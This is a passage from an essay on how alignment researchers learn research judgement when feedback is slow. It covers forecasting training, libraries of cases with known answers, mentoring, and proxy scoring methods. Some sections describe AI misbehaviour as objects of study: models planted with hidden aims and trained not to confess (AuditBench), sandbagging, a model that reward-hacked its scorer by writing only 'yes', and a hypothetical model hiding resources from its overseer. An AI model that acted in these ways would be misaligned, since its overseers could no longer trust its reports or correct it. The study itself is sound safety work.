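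A follow-up, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), examined what else was associated with accuracy. The best forecasters were more open-minded, reasoned better, knew more about politics, spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often. They also regarded forecasting as a skill that required deliberate practice. This supports Ericsson's view only weakly, because people who discover that they are good at something may become more willing to practise it. The link between frequent updating and accuracy may also be partly due to timing, since a forecast made the week before an election is easier than one made the year before.

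### Questions decades away

The tournament's questions resolved much sooner than those that matter for threat models. For example, a question on who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012 opened in September 2011 and resolved the following May. The published results could include only questions that had resolved by 2016, so the longest possible horizon was about five years.

Nobody can yet know whether this training improves forecasts of events decades away. A volunteer who took it in 2011 and made a twenty-year forecast that year could not get a score until 2031. Even then, she would have only a few such forecasts, and the effect of training is too small to detect without hundreds.

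Some of what a newcomer learns in training should carry over to a field with slow feedback. She might give a 30% chance that a future model will hide its aims and a 40% chance that it will hide them and escape detection. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every case in which the model hides its aims undetected is also a case in which it hides them. She can correct this error without waiting for any outcome. Listing assumptions and imagining the best case should also help, since people who have come to believe one frightening story tend to neglect the alternatives.

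Other parts of the training depend on a record of similar past cases. A forecaster who wants to know whether a president will lose power can count how many presidents in a similar position did. There is no such record for civilisations losing control of their AI systems. The comparisons she might use instead, such as past technologies or the arrival of new species, give very different answers, and choosing among them takes the sort of judgement that the training was supposed to improve.

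In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters underestimated the next three years of AI progress by even more than the experts did. Skill at political forecasting may therefore not carry over to AI even over three years, let alone over decades.

Calibration training has a similar limit. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes how the grant-making organisation commissioned a computer game to train its staff, then released it to the public. Players of such games typically answer questions with known answers and say how sure they are, so they can find out in an afternoon whether they are right 70% of the time when they feel 70% sure. This is a quick way to correct general overconfidence. But a player who learns to distrust her memory of capital cities has learned little about how far to trust her feeling that a threat model is correct, especially since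 people's skill varies so much from one task to another.

### Libraries of cases with known answers

Medicine has a more direct way to speed up slow feedback. A radiologist who dismisses a faint shadow on a chest X-ray may not learn for years, if ever, that it was a tumour. Her teachers can instead give her old X-rays from patients whose diagnoses are now known. She diagnoses each one, then sees the confirmed answer before going on to the next.

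A library of past images deals with all four defects of feedback. The disease has already run its course, so a trainee can check her answer without delay, and she can read dozens of images in an afternoon. A biopsy or an operation has usually settled the diagnosis, so the answers contain little noise. Teachers can also include images that the original doctor wrongly passed as normal, which removes much of the selection. The nurses' training programme described earlier taught people which cues to look for, whereas a library also lets them practise using those cues.

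The number of cases matters because each one teaches less than the last. Ericsson and colleagues report that when people practise easy tasks for speed, their improvement follows a power law:

*T* = *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ

Here *T* is the time the task takes, *N* is the number of attempts so far, *a* is the time the first attempt took, and *b* measures how fast the person learns. If *b* is 0.2, every doubling of *N* cuts the time by about 13%, whether from 10 attempts to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Accuracy in diagnosis or research may not follow the same curve, but if errors fell at this rate, someone who had seen 10 cases would need to reach 640 to cut her errors by a little more than half. That would take about six working weeks at 20 cases a day, but 210 years at three projects a year.

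Practice on a library of X-rays can't replace years of clinical experience. Ericsson and colleagues cite evidence that the people who are best at diagnosing X-rays have more than ten years of experience. The library also supplies the X-rays, whereas a doctor on a ward has to decide which patients need one. Prediction tests for researchers have the same limit, because they supply the questions.

A library can also mislead trainees if its cases are unrepresentative. Suppose a trainee correctly spots 90% of fractures and wrongly reports a fracture in 20% of healthy bones. If half the images in the library show a fracture, she will be right about 82% of the time when she reports one. In a clinic where only a tenth of patients have a fracture, with the same skill, she will be right about only a third of the fractures she reports. She would need to learn how common fractures are in the clinic before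 she could trust her reports.

The method works because its cases have known answers. Any laboratory could build a library for tactical taste from its own past experiments, and Wen and colleagues' 6,000 pairs of published methods already come close to a library for project taste. A library for threat models could include narrower questions that experiments have settled, such as what happens to a model trained on insecure code, but none of its cases could show how a full threat scenario turns out.

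A library of past warnings about other technologies would contain cases with known outcomes. However, its editors would have to find forgotten warnings as well as famous ones, or trainees would misjudge how often warnings come true. They would also have to assume that the signs of real danger in chemistry or aviation resemble those in AI, an assumption that no case in the library could test.

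## What alignment researchers report about learning judgement

Alignment researchers have had to develop their judgement without a collection of resolved threat models to learn from, and several have written about how they think they did it. In such testimony, a researcher can report what she did and how her confidence grew, but she can't observe how she would have turned out with different habits. The accounts are still useful because nobody seems to have run a trial of training in research taste, and some of these researchers have watched many newcomers try to learn it.

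### Nanda on learning from few examples

Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal calculations. He also mentors newcomers through MATS, a programme that pairs them with established researchers. In essays published in 2025, he argues that talent matters but that people mostly learn their research taste.

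Nanda compares a newcomer's intuition to an untrained neural network, which needs many varied examples before it performs well. Research provides few examples, so a newcomer has to find more of them or learn more from each.

Nanda thinks a mentor is probably the best source of extra examples. In machine learning, a model can learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, or it can try things and wait for a reward. Nanda compares asking a mentor to the first method and doing research to the second, which is slow. He suggests that before a newcomer asks her mentor whether to run experiment A or B, she predict the mentor's answer and reasons. If she is wrong, she finds out what the mentor knew or considered that she didn't. She then restates the mentor's reasoning in her own words and asks what she has missed, which Nanda describes as one of his most effective ways of learning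 from people.

A mentor who explains an answer gives task information, which was the most helpful kind of feedback in the laboratory experiments. But the experimenters knew how the cues related to the outcomes, while a mentor has only an opinion about how they relate.

Published papers are another source of examples. A newcomer can read why a team did a study, then guess its methods and results before reading on. Nanda warns that papers are a biased sample, because failures often go unpublished, and that many are badly flawed. New researchers often assume everything in a paper was done for a good reason.

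A researcher can learn more from her own projects by writing down predictions, keeping a log, and holding a post-mortem to work out whether each result came from luck, execution or judgement. The predictions are probably the most reliable of these, since she can't revise them afterwards. The post-mortem depends on her finding the right explanation, and a model that Wen and colleagues trained on explanations of past results still did no better than guessing.

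Nanda would have newcomers practise the skills with the fastest feedback first.

| Skill | Typical feedback | How newcomers should practise it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, running and debugging experiments | Minutes to hours | Projects of one to five days, for two to four weeks, after at most a month on the basics |
| Setting priorities and knowing when to change direction | Weeks | Sprints of one to two weeks, each followed by a post-mortem |
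| Having good research ideas | Months | Later; at first, borrow an idea, for example by extending a paper |

He recommends changing project after each sprint unless the work is going very well. Someone who did this every two weeks would finish about 26 small projects a year and reach the 37 cases of the earlier calculation in under a year and a half instead of twelve years. However, she would learn from each sprint only whether an idea looks promising after two weeks, so she could learn to prefer ideas that show results quickly.

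Nanda also warns that people generally become convinced of their ideas well before their intuitions are correct. He doesn't want them to suppress this conviction, because it helps them persevere when a project is going badly. Instead, he recommends writing down why an exciting idea seems good, then pursuing it and seeing it fail in unexpected ways. He often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas, and says a few such failures tend to help a lot.

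This remedy is much harder to apply to threat models, which rarely fail so clearly. Nanda says his field, interpretability, has unusually short feedback loops, and a newcomer can test many ideas about a small model with modest computing power. He also says that taste often transfers poorly from other fields, so his experience is good evidence about learning interpretability but weaker evidence about learning which dangers are real. He reports a decent hit rate for his intuitive recommendations but gives no figures.

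Nanda's views have changed too. By December 2025 he was pessimistic about ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and favoured a more pragmatic approach. He deserves credit for responding to how the research had gone, but a student who had learned to predict his earlier answers might now make predictions he would reject.

### Olah's ratings out of ten

Chris Olah has spent much of his career on the same problem as Nanda. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he divides research ability into taste and technique. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop, because the feedback is so slow.

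He thinks the most useful exercise is for a newcomer to list problems that might be important and have someone else, ideally her mentor, rate each from one to ten. If she disagrees with a rating, she can discuss it or even run the experiment. He also suggests reading the history of science and writing about why particular problems matter. For technique, he recommends programming alongside someone who is good at it, since people pass on a lot this way that they would struggle to explain.

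If a mentor rates ten ideas an hour, a newcomer can collect 153 cases in about 15 hours. Collecting that many from her own projects would take her about 50 years.

But her accuracy then depends on the mentor's. Suppose her ratings correlate with the mentor's at 0.9, and the mentor's correlate with success at 0.3. If her departures from the mentor's ratings are noise, her ratings will correlate with success at 0.27. Even copying the mentor perfectly would only raise this to 0.3. For threat models, nobody knows how well the mentor's ratings correlate with success.

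Senior researchers' judgement clearly helps with technical questions. One alignment researcher recalls getting stuck on the mathematics in a master's thesis. An hour with a PhD student achieved more than several hours alone, and a professor then found something that worked within fifteen minutes. Everyone could see that the professor was right. A mentor who rates a threat model two out of ten may sound just as confident, but no derivation can show by the end of the meeting whether the rating is right.

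The exercise could miss good ideas that are unpopular, as Olah's own career shows. He compares research to a market in which people can work on problems that everyone considers important or look for undervalued ones, and he mostly tries to do the latter. He described his belief that people can genuinely understand neural networks as a big bet that most others weren't making. If he had asked a typical researcher to rate the idea when he began, it would probably have scored badly. Ratings are therefore more useful to a newcomer for avoiding common mistakes than for judging whether an unpopular idea is good.

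### Arnold's training programme

Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, approaches the problem as a designer of training and forum software rather than as an alignment researcher. He works on the team behind LessWrong, a forum where people discuss a good deal of alignment research. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he argued that people can learn to think better even in fields with poor feedback if they get good at inventing feedback loops and then practise a lot. He wanted to train "research taste in novel domains", mainly for alignment.

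He started with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that need little formal mathematics or physics. He would work on a puzzle until he was 95% confident of his answer, check it, and think about how he could have solved it better. He graded himself partly on the answer but mainly on whether he had learned something new about how to think. He then chose another puzzle that he expected to teach him a lot. Over a longer period, he also tracked whether he was getting better at the puzzles and at his job.

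The 95% target makes overconfidence easy to detect. Someone who claims to be 95% sure but is right only 80% of the time could discover this after about 27 puzzles. At two hours each, that is about 54 hours, so even feedback this clear takes more than a week of full-time work.

Arnold never thought physics puzzles were enough. The introduction to his series of posts, *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, puts them at the concrete end of a range. At the other end, people try to become calibrated at predicting how their own plans will turn out, choosing predictions that would change what they do. A researcher might give an experiment a 60% chance of producing a clear answer by Friday, and predict that she will abandon the project if it doesn't. Because she is practising on her own work, she relies less on skills carrying over from puzzles.

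He has reported mixed results. In *Rationality Research Report*, written six months later, he says he needed 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at the puzzles, and 30 to 50 hours over several months to improve at a video game. He found the practice exhausting, and it used up the best hours of his working day. He also found it hard to turn the important questions about his plans into clear predictions, and stopping to make them interrupted his thinking. He reduced some of these problems by recording predictions quickly with a browser extension, and by writing "PROMISING" beside an idea so he could come back to it later.

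Arnold then looked for skills that people could learn faster, especially making better plans. Participants stated their goals, wrote at least five plans, listed the assumptions behind each one, and roughly estimated its value. He tried a one-day workshop on thinking skills while MATS was running at his workplace, and followed up individually with three participants. He also considered training "generalized research taste" by having people predict expert judgements in several unrelated fields, to see which intuitions carried over. He liked this idea but said it would take a very long time and might not work well.

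About two years after he began, he had worked on the project full-time for six or seven months and run six workshops for about four people each. Participants in the first workshop paid $200. On average, they valued it at $800 at the time and $1,100 six months later, although some decided that it hadn't been valuable. A later workshop seemed likely to get lower ratings.

These are the participants' opinions of the workshop, and the therapists who felt they were still developing had flat results. In 2023 Arnold had proposed a much better test, in which a large group would work through difficult problems from different fields in random order. If training helps, people who meet a problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who meet it early. If training raised the chance of solving an unfamiliar problem from 50% to 60%, detecting that improvement would take about 305 early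 attempts and 305 late ones, or roughly 50 people trying a dozen problems each. This would be expensive, but a well-funded training programme could probably afford it.

Arnold still considers such a trial the right long-term aim, but he now cares more about whether the training helps people in their jobs, since an average effect wouldn't tell a particular person whether the training was worth her time. His focus is reasonable for someone deciding whether to continue, but a programme that has to decide what to teach hundreds of newcomers needs to know the average effect.

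### Whether feedback loops suit an early science

One reader of Arnold's 2023 post objected that insisting on feedback loops could harm alignment research. A loop requires a goal, a way to check how close one is to it, and a way to get closer. Engineers usually have all three, but in a young science nobody yet knows what to aim at, and much of the work is thinking of possibilities that nobody had considered. When Darwin set out on the *Beagle*, he assumed that species were permanent. He predicted rock formations before he reached them, which may have made him a better observer, but it is hard to see what feedback would have suggested to him that species change.

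On this view, researchers in a young science have to stay confused for years, with little to show other people. If colleagues expect quick feedback, researchers will be tempted to avoid the confusing problems or to replace them too early with measurable ones. The reader thought this applied to alignment, which still has no precise, agreed definitions of agency or deception. The reader also thought that curiosity and obsession with a subject help such work more than exercises do.

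A second critic suspected that practice on solved problems mostly helps people solve other trivial ones. He mentioned Michael Faraday as evidence against this, since Faraday got excellent feedback from his experiments and also asked excellent new questions.

Arnold replied that he was proposing a way to train researchers, and that they shouldn't choose their research by how good its feedback is. He agreed that people were drifting towards machine-learning work with clear results and neglecting the harder problems, but said this was already happening without his programme. He said the alternative was for many people to follow their curiosity for years and hope that a few turned out to have good taste. He thought it would be better to teach them to turn vague questions into testable ones without losing what was important. If he didn't have much better exercises within six months, he said, he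 would regard the programme as failing and probably give up.

That test hardly took place, because he worked on the programme for only about six weeks of the next six months. He produced new exercises, but "much better" was too vague a standard to determine whether he had passed.

The critics have the stronger case on how people find new questions. An exercise supplies the question, and nobody had thought to look for emergent misalignment before Betley's team came across it. But the discovery also supports Arnold, because the team could check the strange result by training more models. Like Faraday, they could run quick experiments and were free to follow up a surprising result. The main danger is that a programme will reward newcomers for answering the questions it sets and leave them no time to ask their own.

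It is harder to know whether there are general thinking skills to train. A commenter on Arnold's second report argued that a skill such as breaking a problem into parts is almost entirely knowledge of the particular field, so a general version would soon stop helping. The commenter also thought most discoveries came from researchers who happened to work in the right place. Arnold more or less accepted this as a description of science, but said the usual process was too slow for the problems he cared about.

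### The case for theory

Some researchers conclude that explicit theory has to settle the important questions if trial and error can't. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger from superhuman AI, complains that modern AI engineers train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without understanding the minds that result. He expects that, by default, such a mind will care about various things that happened to go along with reward in training, rather than what its developers ask or even train it to care about.

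If Soares is right, a model can pass every test for the wrong reasons. He has also argued that abilities will carry over to new situations better than good values will. A system with a false belief about physics will correct it when its plans fail. A system with a slightly wrong idea of what people value may not get the same kind of feedback, and the error can grow along with the system's power. Soares describes an art of recognising that the details of a complicated system would probably horrify you, and being horrified before you see them. A researcher with this kind of judgement distrusts a method, even before an experiment goes wrong, until she understands why it should work on a system that nobody has built.

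One critic answered Soares with the example of the Wright brothers. The brothers started from the accepted aerodynamic theory and found in 1901 that much of its data was wrong. They built a wind tunnel, tested more than 200 wing shapes, and had made over a thousand glides by the end of 1902. According to the critic, they worked out how to steer once their glider was good enough to experiment on. Anyone who had insisted on a theory of steering first would have been relying on the faulty data.

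The same critic described training a language model by rewarding it when a second model answered "yes" to questions about its writing. The second model was more likely to answer "yes" after reading the word "yes". The first model became slightly more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", and eventually wrote nothing else. Theorists had long predicted that models would exploit flaws in their scoring, but engineers found this particular flaw, and several ways to reduce the problem, by experimenting.

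The glider analogy fails on the point that matters most to Soares, because people can try again after a glider crashes. Where a first failure could be the last, researchers have to rely more on theory, and it is hard to know whose theory to trust. A colleague or a proof-checking program can quickly find a gap in a proof, but the proof can't show whether its assumptions describe a real AI system. The Wrights had to discover that their tables were wrong, and alignment theorists have no equivalent of a wind tunnel for testing their assumptions about superhuman systems.

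### The limits of testimony

Readers mostly hear from people whose careers went well. Suppose 100 newcomers enter the field, ten become well known, and eight of those ten kept a log of predictions. If 80 of the original 100 kept one, then those who did were no more likely to become well known than those who didn't. To learn how many kept a log, someone would have to interview the other 90, many of whom will have left the field.

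Olah seems aware of this problem. He left university and did very well, but he advises almost everyone who asks him about it to go to university. The people he saw thrive without a degree had often already completed large projects of their own, and he thinks most people need more outside structure than they would have without university.

Mentors also see a selected group. Nanda says he looks for taste when he assesses people. If he chooses students who already have some, then gives them interesting projects and a lot of help, they will probably do well whether or not predicting his answers taught them anything. He has the same problem as the research lead whose engineers rescued her favourite projects, because the help makes the results hard to interpret.

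None of the four has a comparison group, but each makes a claim that evidence could contradict.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Predicting a mentor's answers helps people develop taste faster (Nanda) | Newcomers randomly assigned to do this later choose projects no better than the others |
| A mentor's ratings can stand in for results (Olah) | Low-rated ideas succeed as often as high-rated ones when both get equal help |
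| Practice can improve thinking in unfamiliar fields (Arnold) | People do no better on problems they meet late in the programme than others do on the same problems early in it |
| Good behaviour in training says little about what a powerful system will care about (Soares) | Models keep the aims their developers intended through several large increases in ability and freedom |

The first three tests are feasible now for ordinary projects. The last would take years, and Soares could reasonably object that a system that passed was still too weak to gain anything by misbehaving.

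A researcher's peers also decide whether she counts as successful. They review her papers, offer her jobs and ask her to mentor others, usually long before anyone knows whether her threat model was right. Arnold observed in 2023 that the most respected alignment researchers still disagreed deeply about many foundational questions, including which parts of the problem would be hard and what counted as progress. They can't all be right, but each can train students to predict his or her answers, and those students will seem to have excellent taste to anyone who agrees with their mentor.

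## Substitute feedback that onboarding can supply

Training programmes can supply several kinds of proxy feedback, which is a score that is available now and stands in for an outcome nobody can observe yet. For example, a newcomer can practise predicting her mentor's answers and improve her score every week, even if her mentor is wrong. Some kinds of proxy feedback are much better than others.

### What makes a stand-in score useful

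A proxy is useful if people who score better on it also judge the real question better. If the two correlate at 0.5, someone one standard deviation above average on the proxy will typically be half a standard deviation above average on the real question. If they correlate at 0.1, her proxy score is almost no help in predicting how well she judges the real question.

A programme that has people practise on a proxy needs evidence that those who improve on the proxy also improve on the real question, not just that performance on the two is correlated. For example, children who know more words tend to read better, so a vocabulary test is a decent measure of reading. But a child who memorises the forty words on the test will raise her score without reading any better.

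A programme could check a proxy for tactical taste within weeks by comparing its scores with the results of experiments. Checking a proxy for project taste would take years and the pooled records of many newcomers. Nobody can directly check a proxy for threat-model taste. Researchers can only try it on questions with known answers and hope that it works the same way on the others.

### Agreement with experts

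Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wanted to prepare officers for events too rare to learn from on the job, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Klein, who had studied fire commanders in the 1980s, helped turn Hintze's method into a training technique called ShadowBox, which Klein and Borders (2016) describe in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*. A trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one she ranks a few options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and writes down her reasons. She then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and records what they noticed that she had missed.

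The experts contribute only once, so a programme can train hundreds of people without taking more of the experts' time. A scenario for alignment researchers might describe a model whose honesty score jumps after a change to its training data. The newcomer could rank four responses: repeat the training run, check whether the model recognises the test, read fifty transcripts, or move on to the next experiment.

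Klein and Borders report three trials.

| Trainees | Time spent | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 29 New York State fire officers | One day | On the last scenario, a score of 86.9 for those who saw the experts' answers and 73.6 for those who didn't |
| About 60 US Marines | 3 hours | On the last scenario, 59% of first choices for those who saw the answers and 44% for those who didn't |
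| 30 US Army officers, with no comparison group | 47 minutes on average | 48% of first choices on the first scenario and 58% on the last |

The scenarios for the Marines and soldiers had three or four decision points each, so the Marines' gain of 15 percentage points is about half a decision per scenario, which is reasonable for three hours. The comparison isn't perfect, because all the Marines who saw the experts' answers were at one base and about half the others were at another, though the two groups started at similar levels. Klein and Borders also belonged to a company named after the method. They acknowledge that they don't know whether closer agreement with the panel improves performance on the job.

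The training was meant to teach Marines to deal with civilians by winning their trust. Klein and Borders recruited eight experts for the panel, then dropped five whose answers didn't fit that approach. They had a good reason, since the five had plenty of combat experience but little experience of working cooperatively with civilians. But if they had kept those five and dropped the other three, the same exercise would probably have taught Marines to be more suspicious, and the Marines' scores could have risen just as much.

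Whoever chooses a panel on threat models would have the same power, but much less evidence about which experts to drop. Even if nobody has biased the selection, the panel's members can share a mistake. In Wen and colleagues' test, a newcomer who had learned to match the majority of the AI researchers perfectly would have picked the better method 49% of the time.

A partial remedy is to have the newcomer predict the rankings of two panels that disagree, for example one of optimists and one of pessimists about what we can learn from present models. She can't do well by adopting one side's opinions, so she has to learn which considerations divide the panels. She could still absorb any mistake that both sides share.

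### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use a similar idea to examine students on cases where doctors disagree. In a script concordance test, a student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns a new fact and rates how much it weakens or supports the diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain that the score depends on how closely the student's ratings match those of a panel of experts. The panel's most popular answer usually earns full marks, and less popular ones earn partial marks. If six of ten panellists choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, a common rule gives a student one point for +1, half a point for +2 and a sixth of a point for 0.

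The format suits threat models because people judge how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind, which they can discuss without knowing the outcome. For example, the diagnosis might be that a model is hiding its aims, and the new fact might be that it stops misbehaving when its instructions mention monitoring.

More experienced people do score higher. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) tested 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and qualified specialists 76.7. This is encouraging, but experienced doctors would probably agree with a panel of experienced doctors whether or not they were right. The university therapists also gained experience without getting better results.

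*Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist examinations in German-speaking countries, mentions evidence that scores predict how well candidates reason in later oral examinations. This evidence is more useful because the oral examination is a separate test, although its examiners are also doctors and may share the panel's habits. The review also reports that panellists can misunderstand the five-point scale and that a three-point scale has been recommended instead.

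For onboarding, the score matters less than the explanation behind it. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* notes that it is difficult to give students clear and helpful feedback from these tests. A newcomer told that most of the panel chose +1 learns their opinion but not their reasons. ShadowBox does better because its experts write their reasons down.

### Scoring judgement without an answer key

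A programme could avoid depending on experts by looking only at the pattern of a newcomer's own judgements. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argued that any expert must be able to do two things: tell different cases apart, and treat similar cases alike. They combined these into the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index:

index = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Someone rates several cases, then rates them again later. Discrimination is the variance between her ratings of different cases, and inconsistency is the variance between her repeated ratings of the same case. With four cases and two ratings of each, the calculation is:

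- Discrimination: average the two ratings of each case, subtract the overall average, square the four differences, add them up, multiply by 2 and divide by 3.
- Inconsistency: for each case, square the difference between the two ratings and halve it. Add up the four results and divide by 4.

Suppose three newcomers rate four research proposals out of ten, then do so again a month later.

| Newcomer | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C | Proposal D | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
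|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8, 7 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 9, 8 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 28 |
| Erratic | 7, 4 | 6, 8 | 3, 5 | 7, 6 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| Counts equations | 2, 2 | 9, 9 | 6, 7 | 4, 4 | 18.5 | 0.125 | 148 |

Someone who rated at random would score around 1, so the erratic newcomer's ratings contain little but noise. She can find this out within a month, before anyone has run any of the projects. The newcomer who counts the equations in each proposal gets by far the best score, because counting is easy to repeat and separates the proposals clearly. But the number of equations may have nothing to do with which proposals will work, and everyone in a laboratory could score highly by counting them.

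Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did difficult sums in their heads, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine positions. People with a higher index tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. Both figures are rough because so few people took part, and the true correlation for golf could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

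The golf result is impressive because the calculation used only how far each ball travelled and which putts came from the same place. But a golfer who always hit the ball 20% too far would have had an excellent index despite missing every putt. Closeness to the group's average was a better guide to accuracy than the index in both experiments, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. This makes sense for people who can already add and putt, because their errors largely cancel out in the average. Nobody knows whether the same is true of people who judge threat models.

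*How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on tasks unrelated to predicting events correctly. In one, people put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" in made-up intelligence reports. Others were probability puzzles. The superforecasters matched or outperformed the other groups on consistency, discrimination and logical coherence. Accurate people therefore tend to have these qualities, but the equation counter shows that someone can have them without being accurate.

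Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. Mellers and colleagues mention a study in which 27 family doctors estimated the chance of heart failure in written cases, some of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeats, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. At least one of the two must have been quite inaccurate, and this was clear without knowing what happened to the patient. Repeating cases could similarly show a newcomer which of her opinions about threat models depend on her mood.

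### Models with planted flaws

The model organisms that Hubinger recommends have known answers, so they can also be used to train researchers. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden aim or habit, and other teams try to discover it and get feedback as soon as they submit their guesses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues report that three of four teams succeeded in such a game. With only four teams, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about one in five to nearly 100%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied the format to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

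*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides enough models for repeated practice. The researchers trained four versions of a language model to show each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on thousands of invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They have released the resulting 56 models, along with smaller versions, for anyone to use.

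The investigator, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
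| Conversation, plus summaries of tests by an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that wrote many varied pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that extra evidence sometimes made an AI investigator perform worse, and that some tools uncovered useful evidence without helping it reach the right answer. The investigator used these tools too little, couldn't separate the signal from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A mentor could watch for the same faults in a newcomer, and the skill of turning evidence into a hypothesis is close to what researchers mean by taste. But because the study tested an AI, it doesn't show how well people would do or whether they would improve with practice.

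Newcomers could easily learn the wrong lesson from these games. With its best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned from conversations. Some of what an investigator detects may therefore be traces left by planting the flaw. A newcomer who practised only on document-trained models might become very good at spotting those traces, which a naturally misaligned model wouldn't have.

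Every model in the set also has a flaw, so a newcomer who always suspects one will never raise a false alarm. A programme should include some models with no planted flaw and tell newcomers roughly how common these are. It should also ask for one explanation with a probability instead of ten guesses, because people asked for ten guesses learn to list possibilities rather than judge how likely each one is.

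The main limitation of auditing games is that designers can only plant flaws they have thought of. Before 2025, nobody designing such a game would have planted the broad malice that appeared in models trained on insecure code. If the whole field misunderstands what dangerous deception looks like, its auditing games will contain the wrong kind of deception, and newcomers will score well for finding it.

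Planted flaws could nevertheless improve the concordance tests. Suppose researchers train twenty models to hide an aim and leave another twenty alone, then find that 12 of the first group and 3 of the second stop misbehaving when their instructions mention monitoring. That sign favours a hidden aim by four to one, at least among models like these. A newcomer could compare her rating of the evidence with this measured figure instead of a panel's opinion. (The numbers are invented, but any laboratory that trains such models could collect real ones.)

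### Predicting other forecasters

Some questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, will not resolve in time for anyone's training. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts on them. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, her best strategy is to do the same.

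Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other could fail if they all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if they all agree. They could win by all saying zero, all repeating the first figure they find online, or all building a careful model. But if they know that at least one of them will build the careful model, the others have to build one too.

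Karger and colleagues also describe a forecaster who cares both about the truth and about the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = (*a* × her own estimate + *b* × what she expects the others to say) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is how much she cares about being right and *b* is how much she cares about the prize. If everyone's information is unbiased, she has no reason to expect the others to differ from her, so she reports what she believes. But suppose she thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, expects the other group to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right. The forecast that serves her best is then (10 + 3 × 2) ÷ 4, or 4%. Alignment researchers know quite well which camps they disagree with, so they are likely to have this incentive to misreport often.

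Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers would become known, such as those about COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three groups. The figures are median errors relative to the unscored group's average, so lower numbers mean better forecasts.

| How people expected to win a prize | Error of best guess | Error over the whole range they gave |
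|---|---|---|
| Being close to the actual outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Being close to superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| By lottery, regardless of accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters' forecasts were as accurate on their best guesses as people who tried to predict the actual outcomes, and slightly less accurate over the whole range. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people take a question seriously. It is weaker evidence about training, because participants answered all the questions before they could learn any results. All the questions also resolved within a month.

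In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Both also underestimated total deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. The teams would have scored well on agreement alone despite these errors. Both could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, so their forecasts were only partly independent.

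In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed slightly from what they believed.

For onboarding, reciprocal scoring is probably most useful for finding out what other people think and why. A newcomer who predicts that the other group will say 2% and finds that it says 15% has discovered a disagreement worth investigating. She should record her own estimate separately, without a prize attached, so that she doesn't gradually replace it with the group's.

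### Chains of near-term indicators

A forecast about catastrophe can't be scored this year, but some of the steps leading to it can. Take the worry that training on long tasks teaches models to hide their aims. A newcomer could break it into a chain:

1. In a small simulated business, a model trained on long tasks hides resources from its overseer more often than one trained on short tasks.
2. The difference grows in a larger model.
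3. A developer finds similar behaviour in a model it was preparing to release.
4. Such behaviour leads to serious harm.

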